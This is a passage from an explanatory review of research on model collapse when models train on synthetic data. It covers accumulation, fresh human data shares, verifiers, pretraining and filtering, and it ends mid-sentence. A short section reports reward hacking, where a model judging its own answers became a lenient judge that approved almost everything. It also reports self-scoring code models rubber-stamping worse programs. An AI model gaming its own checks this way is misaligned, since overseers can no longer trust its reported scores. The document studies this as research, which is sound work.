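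They also constructed a case in which accumulation fails almost immediately. The true data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models can also assign some probability to numbers between 2 and 3. Part of that probability is in a spike, which becomes extremely narrow as the total probability between 2 and 3 increases.

The first model, trained on $n$ human samples, is almost perfect. It gives the region between 2 and 3 a probability of only about $1/(4n)$, but it then generates $n$ samples, so there is about a one in five chance that at least one of them falls there. If one does, the next model places its narrow spike exactly on that sample. This makes the sample so likely that the overall fit improves, even though the model now describes the rest of the data badly, including the human samples that still make up half the dataset.

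This loop passes the gain test because a tiny error causes a much larger one, even though the original data is kept. With a million samples, the first model is almost certainly within about 0.00001 of the truth. But the second model's distance from the truth exceeds a fixed amount with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

In that example, the model family depends on the sample size. Barzilai and Shamir also built a single family that eventually collapses at any sample size $n$. The number of rounds this takes can grow arbitrarily slowly with $n$.

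Barzilai and Shamir call both constructions artificial and doubt that similar failures could occur without such extreme sensitivity. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. That may be too optimistic, because one condition requires every small change in the parameters to alter the output distribution noticeably, and large networks usually have many parameters that can change with little effect. The constructions refute the claim that keeping the original data always prevents collapse, but they are weak evidence that keeping it fails for language models.

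### The cost of treating all data alike

Even when accumulation keeps the error bounded, it can be worse than ignoring the synthetic data. In the regression example, the twentieth model has an error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a model trained only on the original batch. For averages, Amin and colleagues prove that with no new human data, relying entirely on the first batch beats giving all batches equal weight. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that accumulation cannot improve performance over the rounds.

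Synthetic data can still help when human data are scarce. *Collapse or Thrive* fine-tuned a Gemma 2 model for a single round on different mixtures of human and synthetic data. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding roughly 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the test loss. With more human examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it. Removing the synthetic data sometimes lowered the loss more than doubling the human data did.

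Amin and colleagues found a more persistent problem in classification, where a model learns to label examples. They studied empirical risk minimisation, the standard approach, which chooses the model that makes the fewest errors on all the training data, regardless of where the labels came from.

In their example, a rare case makes up one in $n$ examples, so a first dataset of $n$ examples misses it about 37 per cent of the time. The model then has to guess the label for that case and may be wrong. In later rounds, a fraction $\alpha$ of the new labels come from the latest model and the rest are true. The model corrects its mistake only if the true labels for the rare case catch up in number with the wrong ones it generated.

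If models supply more than half of the labels ($\alpha > 1/2$), the correct labels may never catch up with the wrong ones. The chance that the wrong labels stay ahead forever is $2\alpha - 1$, which is 60 per cent when models supply 80 per cent of the labels and 100 per cent in a closed loop. The mistake affects only one in $n$ examples, so the average error remains small.

Other methods can recover from this mistake if some true labels keep arriving. A label that differs from the previous model's answer must be true, since the model would have repeated its own answer. Amin and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns from these disagreements, and its error shrinks towards zero for any $\alpha$ below one. The algorithm needs access to the earlier models and an estimate of $\alpha$, and the proof ignores how much computation it takes. Even so, the data contain enough information to correct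 the mistake, but methods that treat all labels equally don't use it.

### What an archive can and cannot replace

In regression and bell-curve fitting, keeping the original data is enough to bound the average error, even when the human share of the data falls to nearly nothing. Experiments with language models suggest the same, although they are short. The popular claim that only fresh human data can stop the degradation is therefore too strong. Developers who can still tell which data are original can do better, because they can retrain on those data alone at any time and return to the first model's error.

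Neither approach brings the error below that of the first model. In the regression example, an archive can hold the error under 0.165 or return it to 0.10, but that 0.10 comes from the limited size of the original sample. An archive also lacks the rare outputs that its collectors missed and anything people wrote after collection ended.

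## How much fresh human data is enough

New human data can contain rare outputs that an archive lacks. If an output has a probability of one in ten million, a single collection of a million items has about a 10 per cent chance of containing it, while ten separate collections of that size together have a 63 per cent chance.

Fresh human data also pull a model back towards the human distribution. Let $\lambda$ now be the share of each training set that is fresh, and let the rest come from the previous model at a temperature of 1. If that model produces some output 10 percentage points too often, the synthetic part of the next training set has the same excess on average, and the fresh part has none. The excess in the whole set is $10(1-\lambda)$ points, so the gain is $1-\lambda$. A departure from the human distribution halves in about seven rounds with 10 per cent fresh data and in 69 rounds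 with 1 per cent.

With any share of fresh human data above zero, only part of the chance drift from one round carries into the next. The share needed depends on how large each round's new errors are and on whether the loop would amplify old errors without fresh data.

### Fixed or fresh photographs

The claim that only fresh data prevents collapse comes largely from experiments with image generators. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes three training loops that Baraniuk's group compared. One used only synthetic images, another added a fixed set of real images, and the third added new real images each time. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the fresh-data loop avoided degradation. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, report that even with fresh data, a modest amount of synthetic data improved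 the final model in that loop, but performance declined above a certain threshold.

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, reached a different conclusion. In their loop, each model trains on the same original human data plus new output from the latest model. They proved that a model which starts close enough to the best possible fit returns to it if

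$$r\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac{1}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the number of synthetic items per human item, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the human data and the best model of the chosen type. The constants $\alpha$ and $L$ describe the training objective. A large $\alpha$ means that the fit to the human data worsens quickly as the parameters move away from their best values, and a small $L$ means that it would worsen about as quickly on slightly different data. If the best model is perfect, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the condition requires more than two human items for every synthetic one. In that case, four human items per synthetic one keep the gain to at most one third.

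This condition guarantees stability, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether a loop can be stable without it. It can in a simple case, where the model estimates the centre of a bell curve from unlimited data. Each new estimate is the weighted average of the true centre and the old estimate, so the gain is $r/(1+r)$. With ten synthetic items per human item, the gain is 0.91, which is still below one, so the loop is stable but recovers slowly.

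The proof assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, Bertrand and colleagues show that the model stays near the best fit but keeps some error.

In one set of experiments, image generators were repeatedly fine-tuned on synthetic images mixed with all the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a diffusion model called EDM remained stable even with one synthetic image per real one. On 70,000 photographs of faces, it remained stable only with fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. Training on synthetic images alone made every model diverge. With the mixtures, EDM's precision, which tracks how realistic the images are, still fell over the rounds, while its recall, which tracks their variety, rose.

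Part of the disagreement is again about whether levelling off counts as success. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls the disorder "mitigated" if performance levels off below that of the first model. A fixed set of photographs can achieve this. Bertrand and colleagues' loop also favoured their result, because it kept the ratio of real to synthetic images constant. In the Rice group's experiment on faces, synthetic images accumulated, so the real share kept falling.

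Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, show why a constant share matters. If a share $a$ of each training set is human data, their bound on the accumulated shift after $i$ generations is proportional to

$$\frac{1-(1-a)^i}{a} = 1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+\dots+(1-a)^{i-1}$$

Each term is the error from one generation, reduced by the factor $1-a$ in every later round. With a 10 per cent human share, the sum never exceeds 10. With 1 per cent it can reach 100, and with a share near zero it grows in proportion to the number of generations. This proof again uses a fixed set of human data.

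### One outside point per round

Outside data can prevent total collapse from chance drift even when it makes up far less than a constant share of the training data. Jangjoo and colleagues simulated a model that generated rows of ten on/off switches. In each round, they fitted it to 50 synthetic rows and one outside row. The model did not collapse over ten million rounds, because the outside row can always reintroduce what the model has lost.

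Avoiding collapse does not make the model accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues give a general formula for where the parameters end up in the long run. They do not work out the case of two possible outputs, but applying their formula to it gives

$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(2mq,\; 2m(1-q)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's share for one output, $q$ is its true share and $m$ is the number of fresh points per round. The Beta distribution describes a random quantity between 0 and 1. On average $p$ equals $q$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/(2m+1)}$.

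If the true split is 50/50 and each round includes one fresh point, every value of $p$ is equally likely, so at a randomly chosen time the model is as likely to be near a 1/99 split as near the correct one. With 50 fresh points per round, the typical error is about five percentage points.

The number of synthetic samples, $M$, does not appear in the formula, as long as it is much larger than $m$. A larger synthetic batch has less sampling error but also dilutes the fresh points, and in the long run these effects cancel out. However, existing errors shrink more slowly when the batch is larger. With 50 fresh points, an error halves in about 14 rounds if there are 1,000 synthetic points, and in about 14,000 rounds if there are a million. Enough fresh points to limit drift can therefore be far too few to repair damage in a reasonable time.

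Rare outputs require many more fresh points. If an output's true share is 1 per cent and each round has one fresh point, the model's long-run average share for that output is still 1 per cent. But with a very large synthetic batch, its share is below 0.01 per cent about 85 per cent of the time. Keeping the typical error to a tenth of the true share would take about 5,000 fresh points per round, including about 50 examples of that output. For an output with a true share of one in a million, it would take about 50 million fresh points per round.

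Geneticists know the same result from studying migration. Sewall Wright derived this distribution for the share of a gene variant in a partly isolated population that receives migrants from a large one. Drift changes the shares there, and migrants pull them back towards those in the large population. How far the two populations diverge depends on the number of migrants per generation, whatever fraction of the population they make up.

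Conservation biologists often use the rule of thumb that a population should receive one migrant per generation. A migrant carries two copies of most genes, which corresponds to $m=2$. At that rate, the share of a variant would typically be 22 percentage points away from a true share of 50 per cent, so the rule is much better at preventing the loss of common variants than at preserving their proportions.

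### Amplification calls for a share

A fixed number of fresh points is not enough if each round enlarges existing imbalances. Take two outputs close to an even split. Sampling at a temperature of $T$ multiplies a small departure from that split by $1/T$, and mixing in fresh data multiplies the result by $1-\lambda$. The gain is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{T}$$

which is below one only if $\lambda$ is greater than $1-T$. At a temperature of 0.8, the fresh share must exceed 20 per cent.

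Truong and Truong derive the same threshold for any number of outputs, assuming all are equally common in the outside data. They also tested it on a small language model with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, which withstood about 15 per cent more amplification than the formula predicts. They attribute the difference to the system's small size.

At a temperature of 0.8, the threshold is 250 fresh items for 1,000 synthetic items and 250,000 for a million. If chance drift were the only effect, 50 fresh items would keep the typical error of an even split near five percentage points in both cases.

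Above the threshold, a small lead no longer keeps growing, but the model still exaggerates any imbalance in the human data. The next table shows where the two outputs settle after many rounds of the temperature rule and the mixing step at $T=0.8$, ignoring sampling error. The first output starts with a small lead in the 50/50 case and at its true share in the 60/40 case.

| Fresh share | Human data split 50/50 | Human data split 60/40 |
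|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100/0 | 100/0 |
| 10% | 88/12 | 92/8 |
| 15% | 78/22 | 86/14 |
| 25% | 50/50 | 74/26 |
| 50% | 50/50 | 63/37 |

Even when half the data are fresh, the 60/40 split becomes 63/37. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would remove this distortion.

Marchi and colleagues give no numerical threshold, but they point out that the outside data can be extra copies of the original dataset. Developers can therefore draw the required share from an archive, as long as they keep increasing its weight as the amount of synthetic data grows.

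How often developers add fresh data also matters. Near an even split, if they add it only every $j$ rounds, sampling at temperature $T$ makes a small imbalance grow by a factor of $(1/T)^j$, and the fresh share in the last of those rounds must exceed $1-T^j$ to offset that growth. At a temperature of 0.8, adding fresh data every fifth round requires a share of 67 per cent. That is less fresh data in total than five rounds at 20 per cent, but by the fourth round the imbalance is 2.4 times its original size, and rare outputs may already have disappeared. With chance drift, the schedule makes little difference. Adding 500 fresh points every tenth round has about the same long-run effect as adding 50 every round, if the synthetic batches are large.

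### Strong model collapse

Even a large share of human data may not bring the error down to zero. *Strong Model Collapse* proves for linear regression that if a fixed fraction of a dataset is synthetic, enlarging the dataset eventually stops helping, even when that fraction is only 1 per cent.

Estimating an average shows why. Suppose the true average is zero, the synthetic data have an average of $\delta$, and a fraction $s$ of the dataset is synthetic. As the dataset grows, the estimate approaches $s\delta$. Its squared error approaches

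$$s^2\delta^2$$

and more data of the same mixture cannot reduce it further. The regression result has the same form when there are many examples per feature, with $\delta^2$ replaced by a measure of how far the synthetic labels depart from the true ones.

The error floor can be very low. With 1 per cent synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of the squared mismatch, $\delta^2$. If $\delta$ is as large as the standard deviation of a single data point, ordinary sampling error falls to the floor at about 10,000 examples. If $\delta$ is a tenth as large, that takes about a million. "Collapse" in this paper means that scaling up no longer helps, so a model can collapse and still be very accurate.

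The result also depends on the mismatch staying the same as the dataset grows. That is plausible if the synthetic data come from an old model with a persistent bias. If they come from models that improve as they receive more human data, the mismatch shrinks and so does the floor. The paper defines synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from the test distribution, so a biased survey of people would create a floor in the same way. The theorem covers a single round of training, so it describes lasting harm from contamination rather than a vicious circle, in which one model's degraded output would enter the next model's training.

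The same paper finds that larger models generally degrade more when the mismatch is significant. In its theory, the pattern can reverse once a model has more adjustable parameters than there are training examples.

Training on all the synthetic data before the human data can remove the error floor. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) studied stochastic gradient descent, a standard method that adjusts a model a little after each example. When the two kinds of data arrived in random order, the error approached a floor proportional to $s^2$, as before. When all the synthetic data came first, with the same synthetic fraction, the error approached zero as both sets grew. The synthetic data then affected only the model's starting point for training on human data, and that training gradually erased its influence.

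### Weighting new and synthetic data

Developers who can tell human data from synthetic data can also weight them differently. He et al. study a loop in which each round has $n$ new human items and $m$ synthetic items, and developers cannot keep human data from earlier rounds. They mention privacy law as one reason, since users in California can ask platforms to keep their personal information only for a limited time.

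In their simplest case, the model estimates the centre of a bell curve. It gives a weight of $w$ to the average of the new human data and $1-w$ to the average of the synthetic data. Among weights that stay the same in every round, the best one for the long run is

$$w^* = \frac{\sqrt{k^2+4k}-k}{2}, \qquad k=\frac{n}{m}$$

and the long-run squared error is then $w^*$ times that of an estimate from the newest human batch alone. With equal amounts of human and synthetic data, $w^*$ is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. He and colleagues found that the same formula holds approximately in large samples for many other statistical models. Their formulas give these values:

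| Synthetic items per fresh item | Best weight on fresh data | Error with the best weight | Error if all items count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 27% | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A model that ignored the synthetic data and used only the newest human batch would have an error of 1. Synthetic data help because they carry information from earlier human batches that nobody kept. When most of the data are synthetic, counting every item equally loses much of that information, because the fresh data get too little weight and sampling errors build up in the synthetic part.

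Keeping the human data would be even better. A developer who could train on all the human batches from 100 rounds would get an error of 0.01. He et al. show that a loop that doesn't keep old human data can come fairly close to this if the developer adjusts the weight to the planned number of rounds and each round has enough synthetic data.

For the expected squared error of the estimated curve width to stay finite, the weight on fresh data must also exceed $1-\sqrt{(m-1)/(m+1)}$. This is about $1/m$, or roughly the weight of a single item in an unweighted mixture. The result fits Jangjoo and colleagues' finding that countering chance drift takes a certain number of fresh points, though the two results concern different models.

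These results seem to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, which warns that reweighting cannot remove the error floor unless it removes nearly all the synthetic data, but the two papers assume different sources of error. In He and colleagues' loop, the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models learned from finite samples, so larger batches drive the error to zero. Their weights would not protect a model from a generator that consistently errs in the same direction.

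### Can late additions reverse the damage?

Developers who still have the human data can train a new model from scratch, but they may prefer to keep training the damaged one because that takes less compute. Li and Zou's result suggests that enough human data can erase the damage, at least in linear regression, but some errors last much longer than others. Training corrects errors in a feature more slowly if that feature varies little in the data. If each step removes 1 per cent of the remaining error in one feature, 37 per cent of the original error is left after 100 steps. For a feature with a tenth of the variance, each step removes 0.1 per cent, and 90 per cent is left. The model's average score could therefore recover well before its performance on unusual cases does.

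Polluted datasets are harder to repair when nobody knows which items are synthetic. If 90 per cent of a dataset is synthetic, reducing that share to 10 per cent by adding human data would take eight times as much new data as the dataset already contains. Identifying the original human 10 per cent and training only on that might work better, even though it is small.

If the loop also amplifies common outputs, reversing a collapse can take more fresh data than preventing it. Truong and Truong show that with three or more outputs, a balanced state and a collapsed state can both be stable under the same conditions. For example, if 50 outputs are equally common in the human data and models sample at a temperature of 0.8, their equation gives 30 per cent fresh data as enough to keep a balanced model balanced. But if one output has already taken over, 30 per cent only reduces that output's share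 to about 54 per cent. Restoring the balance takes about 40 per cent fresh data.

In Truong and Truong's equation, a large enough share of fresh data reverses this kind of collapse, although they call it irreversible and argue that adding data late fails. Raising the temperature to 1 would also remove the barrier, and any constant share of fresh data would then gradually restore the balance.

Lost knowledge can be recovered only if a source for it still exists. Marchi and colleagues warn that the internet will eventually become useless for training unless somebody preserves a copy from before generative models. That warning is too strong if people keep publishing enough new work of their own, but new work mostly reflects what people know and say now. A large enough sample of fresh writing will include a rare word that is still in use, but it cannot bring back a dialect that nobody speaks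 any more and whose only records were deleted.

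## Checking outputs and other substitutes for new human data

A compiler, a physics simulator or an answer key can bring outside information into the training loop, as fresh human data does. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) finds a recurring pattern in published results, in which training mostly on a model's own output fails without a lasting outside signal. Loops with strict automatic checks or softer but stable references can succeed.

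This suggests that the loop needs something outside the model that can tell good outputs from bad ones, whether or not people write anything new. Such a verifier helps only if it rejects enough of the mistakes the model makes.

### Generate, test, keep, retrain

A model generates answers to a set of questions, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one. Developers train the next model on the accepted answers and may then repeat the process with the new model.

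The method relies on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues demonstrated this in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) with a small network that computed eigenvalues, a set of numbers describing a matrix. After the network had trained on 200,000 solved problems, 20 per cent of its answers were within 1 per cent of the correct values. When it produced 50 candidates per problem, at least one was that close 60 per cent of the time. But the candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19 per cent of the time, so the network could produce good answers without being able to pick them out.

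A new network trained on 10 million unchecked answers performed worse than the model that generated them. When a perfect verifier checked the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also derived how good a verifier must be, for questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the share of generated answers that are wrong, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct answer, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After checking, correct answers outnumber wrong ones if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that

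$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, the next model is then perfectly accurate in their theory. Above the threshold, it learns the opposite of the truth.

| Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Error rate at which training fails |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no check) | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% |

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so a verifier can discard half of the correct answers and still work well. In the eigenvalue experiment, a verifier that kept every correct answer and roughly half of the wrong ones was enough for the new model to match the old one. The formula would have required a stricter verifier, because the generator was wrong 80 per cent of the time.

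The jump from perfect to useless depends on unlimited data and on errors that behave like random noise. Yi, Liu and colleagues object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) that a generator's mistakes have more structure than random noise. If a model gets 10 per cent of answers wrong because it misunderstands one topic, correct answers on other topics will not cancel out those mistakes.

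### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

A verifier can be accurate on ordinary answers and still be useless for a particular generator. If both are wrong about the same things, the verifier accepts the generator's mistakes at the same rate as its correct answers, so $\psi$ equals $\phi$ and checking works no better than keeping every answer.

A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 summarise news articles and compared several ways of selecting its summaries for training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting the Llama 2 summaries to which Llama 3 assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Selection by Llama 2 itself worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 selected examples that were easier to learn, and note that the extra articles also added new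 information. The best selection method compared each summary with one by a professional writer. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries, ranked this way, beat training on the entire set of human summaries.

Song and colleagues let code models score their own programs. In the clearest case, the scores rose while the programs got worse, which they call a rubber stamp. They prove that if a model gives all its likely outputs the same score, filtering by that score has no effect on the training data. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, programs that passed self-review were no more likely to run than unreviewed ones. Self-review was not always worse than an outside check, though, since it gave the best final score on one of the tests for three of the four models.

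The problem is worse when training changes the verifier along with the generator. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which one network both writes answers and judges whether they meet a list of requirements. The network can earn more reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. In a simple version of this set-up, the judge came to approve almost everything, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 training steps.

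Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, nevertheless prove that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs according to its own confidence. This result is compatible with the failures above, because keeping errors from growing is easier than correcting them. A confidence filter can discard low-confidence outputs, but it cannot detect mistakes made with high confidence.

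### Convergence on the verifier's errors

Even an independent verifier can bias the models if the training loop runs for long enough. Yi and colleagues analyse linear regression with a verifier that accepts data close to its own estimate of the truth. Without the verifier, each model is on average the same as the one before, so the gain is one. Adding the verifier brings the gain below one, but the models move towards the verifier's estimate rather than the truth.

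Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's estimate is 3, and the first model's estimate is −2. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the next three models' estimates are 0.5, 1.75 and about 2.4. The second model's error is a quarter of the first's, but the fourth model's error is larger than the first's. A developer could therefore report a success after one round and a failure after ten.

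Yi and colleagues tested verification over 40 rounds, using a generator of handwritten digits initially trained on only 500 real images and a verifier trained on 60,000. For each digit, they kept the 10% of outputs that the verifier rated most realistic. Without verification, the images degraded severely. With it, a score for distance from real images (lower is better) improved to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. The improvement then levelled off, partly because the verifier rejected too many of the digit styles that were hard to generate. With weaker verifiers, the images stopped improving sooner or got worse.

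The generator needed no new human images, but the verifier had been trained on 120 times as many human images as the generator. The verifier's decisions to accept or reject images passed some of the information in that larger set to the generator.

### Repairing outputs instead of rejecting them

Correcting synthetic data can add outside knowledge without discarding any samples. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* tests this on a model that turns written descriptions into human movements. Each generation trained on the original recordings plus synthetic movements from the previous model. Without correction, the model's movements after 50 generations no longer matched the descriptions or obeyed the laws of physics. When a physics simulator corrected the synthetic movements before each round of training, the model avoided collapse, even with as many synthetic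 movements as real ones.

The accompanying theory extends Bertrand and colleagues' stability condition. It describes correction as mixing the model's distribution $p_\theta$ with that of the best possible model, $p_{\theta^*}$:

$$\frac{p_\theta+\gamma\,p_{\theta^*}}{1+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the correction. This divides the upper bound on the gain by $1+\gamma$, so a correction of strength 1 halves it. The proof assumes a corrector that already points towards the best model, whereas a simulator corrects only physics. It can stop a foot from passing through the floor, but it has no information about whether a walk looks sad.

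*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* uses an image generator's bad outputs to identify changes to avoid. The researchers trained a copy of the generator on pictures the generator had made, which made the copy worse. They then adjusted the original in the opposite direction. If training on synthetic images moved a prediction from 10 to 12, the adjusted model might predict 8. On one set of photographs, the original's distance from real images was 2.56, the degraded copy's was 6.07 and the adjusted model's was 1.73.

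With suitable settings, this process ran for 100 generations without degradation, using a fixed archive of real images and no outside verifier. This is strong evidence that fresh human data is not always needed. The method can work because an ordinary model does not extract all the information in its training images, but the method cannot recover anything that no image in the archive shows.

### Tests, proofs and mostly wrong answers

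Program tests and proof checkers are attractive verifiers because their criteria stay the same as the model changes. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can accept a program that fails on other inputs. A proof checker examines every step of a formal proof and accepts the proof only if all of them are valid, so $\psi$ is zero for the stated theorem. Even a generator that fails 999 times in 1,000 can then produce a training set containing only valid proofs, although each accepted proof takes about 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier system that used a symbolic reasoning program to check solutions to Olympiad geometry problems.

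A verifier can't help with a problem that the model never solves. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025) show in *Escaping Collapse* that a poor outside source of answers is enough to fill this gap. In each round, the model tries every question several times, and a perfect verifier keeps the correct answers. Questions the model got wrong every time go to the outside source, which has to be right on only a fraction $\beta$ of them. Nobody checks the outside answers, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

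The next model can reproduce the outside answers, so the check can pick out the correct ones from its later attempts. In the theory, the share of questions the model rarely answers correctly shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\beta$ per round. If the outside source is right 10 per cent of the time, the formula guarantees 99 per cent accuracy on the training questions after about 74 rounds. With 7,000 questions, each round would require about 175 attempts per question. The proof also assumes that the model fits its training data exactly.

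Amin and colleagues tried five rounds on school mathematics problems with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model:

| Training | Problems solved in the final test |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 21.9% |
| Five rounds, no check | 15.3% |
| Five rounds, correct answers only | 37.1% |
| Five rounds, correct answers plus the weak source | 44.6% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% |

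The weak source was the original Gemma model, which got more attempts at the hard problems, and its answers were checked against an answer key. The model improved without training on any human-written solutions, but people had written the problems and the answer key.

### Correct answers can still become alike

Checking answers for correctness does not stop the mix of correct answers from changing. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method 60 per cent of the time, by another 20 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 20 per cent. A perfect check raises the two methods' shares to 75 and 25 per cent but leaves their ratio at three to one. The rarer method can still disappear by chance in later rounds of training, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would change the ratio to nine to one. The check would detect neither change, because it passes any correct answer.

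Checking can also skew the mix of problems in the training data. If a model attempts each problem 32 times, a problem it solves 90 per cent of the time contributes about 29 correct answers, while one it solves 1 per cent of the time usually contributes none. If developers keep every correct answer, the next model trains mostly on problems the previous one already solved well. Amin and colleagues counter this by using outside help on the unsolved problems.

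Their programming experiment shows that a model's success rate can rise without the model solving a wider range of problems. After five rounds of keeping only correct programs, the model's success rate on the training problems rose from 23 to 63 per cent for a single attempt, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 69 per cent. Adding the weak source raised that share to 84 per cent. In the mathematics experiment, however, checking alone raised the share solved at least once in eight attempts from 63 to 73 per cent. These figures do not measure how many different solutions survived.

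A rule that rewards distinct outputs can protect variety. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on human language in which participants learned made-up words for moving coloured shapes, and each participant's answers became the lesson for the next. The words started as random strings. Within a few generations, people reused a small set of words, such as "tuge" for everything that moved horizontally. The language had become easier to learn, but it no longer distinguished many of the scenes.

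The researchers then repeated the experiment with one change. Whenever several scenes had the same word, they kept only one of those scenes to teach the next person. With repeated copying, the participants' words developed meaningful parts, such as a prefix for blue and a suffix for bouncing, that could be used to describe new combinations.

Jarvis and colleagues analysed a similar process, called iterated learning, in simple neural networks that each stopped training early. A single-layer network weakens every pattern in each generation. If each generation learns 90 per cent of each association, only 35 per cent remains after ten generations, and eventually the language disappears. Deeper networks can preserve the structured part while losing the irregular part.

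This loss was useful because the original words were random and their irregularities meant nothing. But many of the irregularities in human text are facts, names and exceptions. A loop that settles on general rules could improve grammar or arithmetic while erasing facts such as the date of a minor battle.

### Synthetic data in pretraining

Developers also use synthetic text in pretraining, a model's long first stage of training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters to compare ordinary web pages with two kinds of text from a 7-billion-parameter model. That model rewrote web pages in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and it wrote textbook chapters from outlines based on web pages.

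With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same test loss five to ten times as fast as models trained on ordinary web pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Training only on textbooks gave notably worse results, especially with little data. A mixture with one third textbooks overtook ordinary web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks did not.

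Some of the difference is probably because a rewritten page keeps much of what its human author wrote, while a generated textbook depends more on what the model learned in training. The web pages in the comparison were also unfiltered, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad prose.

*It's All Training* (2026) goes further with SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens and no ordinary web text. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH outscored otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a similarly sized model trained on far more text, but lagged well behind on tests of broad web knowledge.

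SYNTH still contains a lot of human information. Its base is 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of articles that volunteer editors consider vital. The researchers added cooking recipes and chose the tasks, question styles and fictional user profiles. They found that asking one large model for questions gave a narrow range of phrasings, so they deliberately varied these features. The models that generated the text were trained on other data, and a leading commercial or research model supplied example answers for them.

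Neither study tests whether collapse is a vicious circle, because each covers a single round of learning from another model's output. The SYNTH researchers argue that varied tasks and human source articles reduce the risk of collapse, but they did not train a second generation on text from the first. The result would depend on what each generation rewrote. If they all rewrote the same Wikipedia articles, each could restore facts that the previous one left out, but if each rewrote only the previous one's text, an omitted fact would be missing from all later versions.

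### Keeping synthetic text out

Developers can also try to remove synthetic text before training. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole collections by how varied their vocabulary is, how often rare phrases appear, and how much several small language models agree about the text. It flags a collection as suspicious if it differs from a sample written before generative models became widespread, so the method itself needs an archive of human text.

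Legal documents, medical notes and computer code can resemble synthetic text because they are repetitive. With a simple cut-off, the system flagged about four times as many clean samples as intended. Adjusting the method and calibrating it for each field brought the rate close to its target. Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data in their small training test, so they could not show that filtering helps. They also found that removing too much data was risky.

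Even a fairly accurate filter can discard a lot of human writing. A collection of a million documents might include 100,000 synthetic ones. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the human documents would remove 90,000 synthetic documents and 45,000 human ones, and leave 10,000 synthetic documents behind. If most of the discarded human documents are contracts and medical notes, the filter itself has made the data less varied.

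Watermarking avoids some of this guesswork. The generator slightly favours certain word choices to leave a statistical pattern that a detector can find. Developers can recognise only text from generators that add a watermark, and rewriting the text may weaken the pattern.

Another approach changes how much a model learns from each word, so nobody has to identify synthetic documents. *ForTIFAI*, by Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues in the journal npj Artificial Intelligence, describes a training method that ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above some threshold. This keeps the model from becoming even more confident about its most predictable words. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing, so the method delays collapse but does not rule it out. Parker (2026) reports on the paper in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from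 Other AIs*, and *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) also discusses it.

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies when a developer can, in principle, cope with synthetic text. In its game, an opponent secretly picks a language, meaning an infinite set of valid strings, and reveals examples one at a time. The generator must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Under replay, the opponent may also show the generator its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones, without labelling them.

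Ignoring every string that the generator has already produced, which resembles filtering by watermark, is not a reliable defence. The opponent could show only old outputs, and the generator would learn nothing new. The generator would also ignore genuine examples that it had happened to produce itself. Racca and colleagues solve this in some cases by restricting what the generator may produce early on.

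Their results depend on what counts as success:

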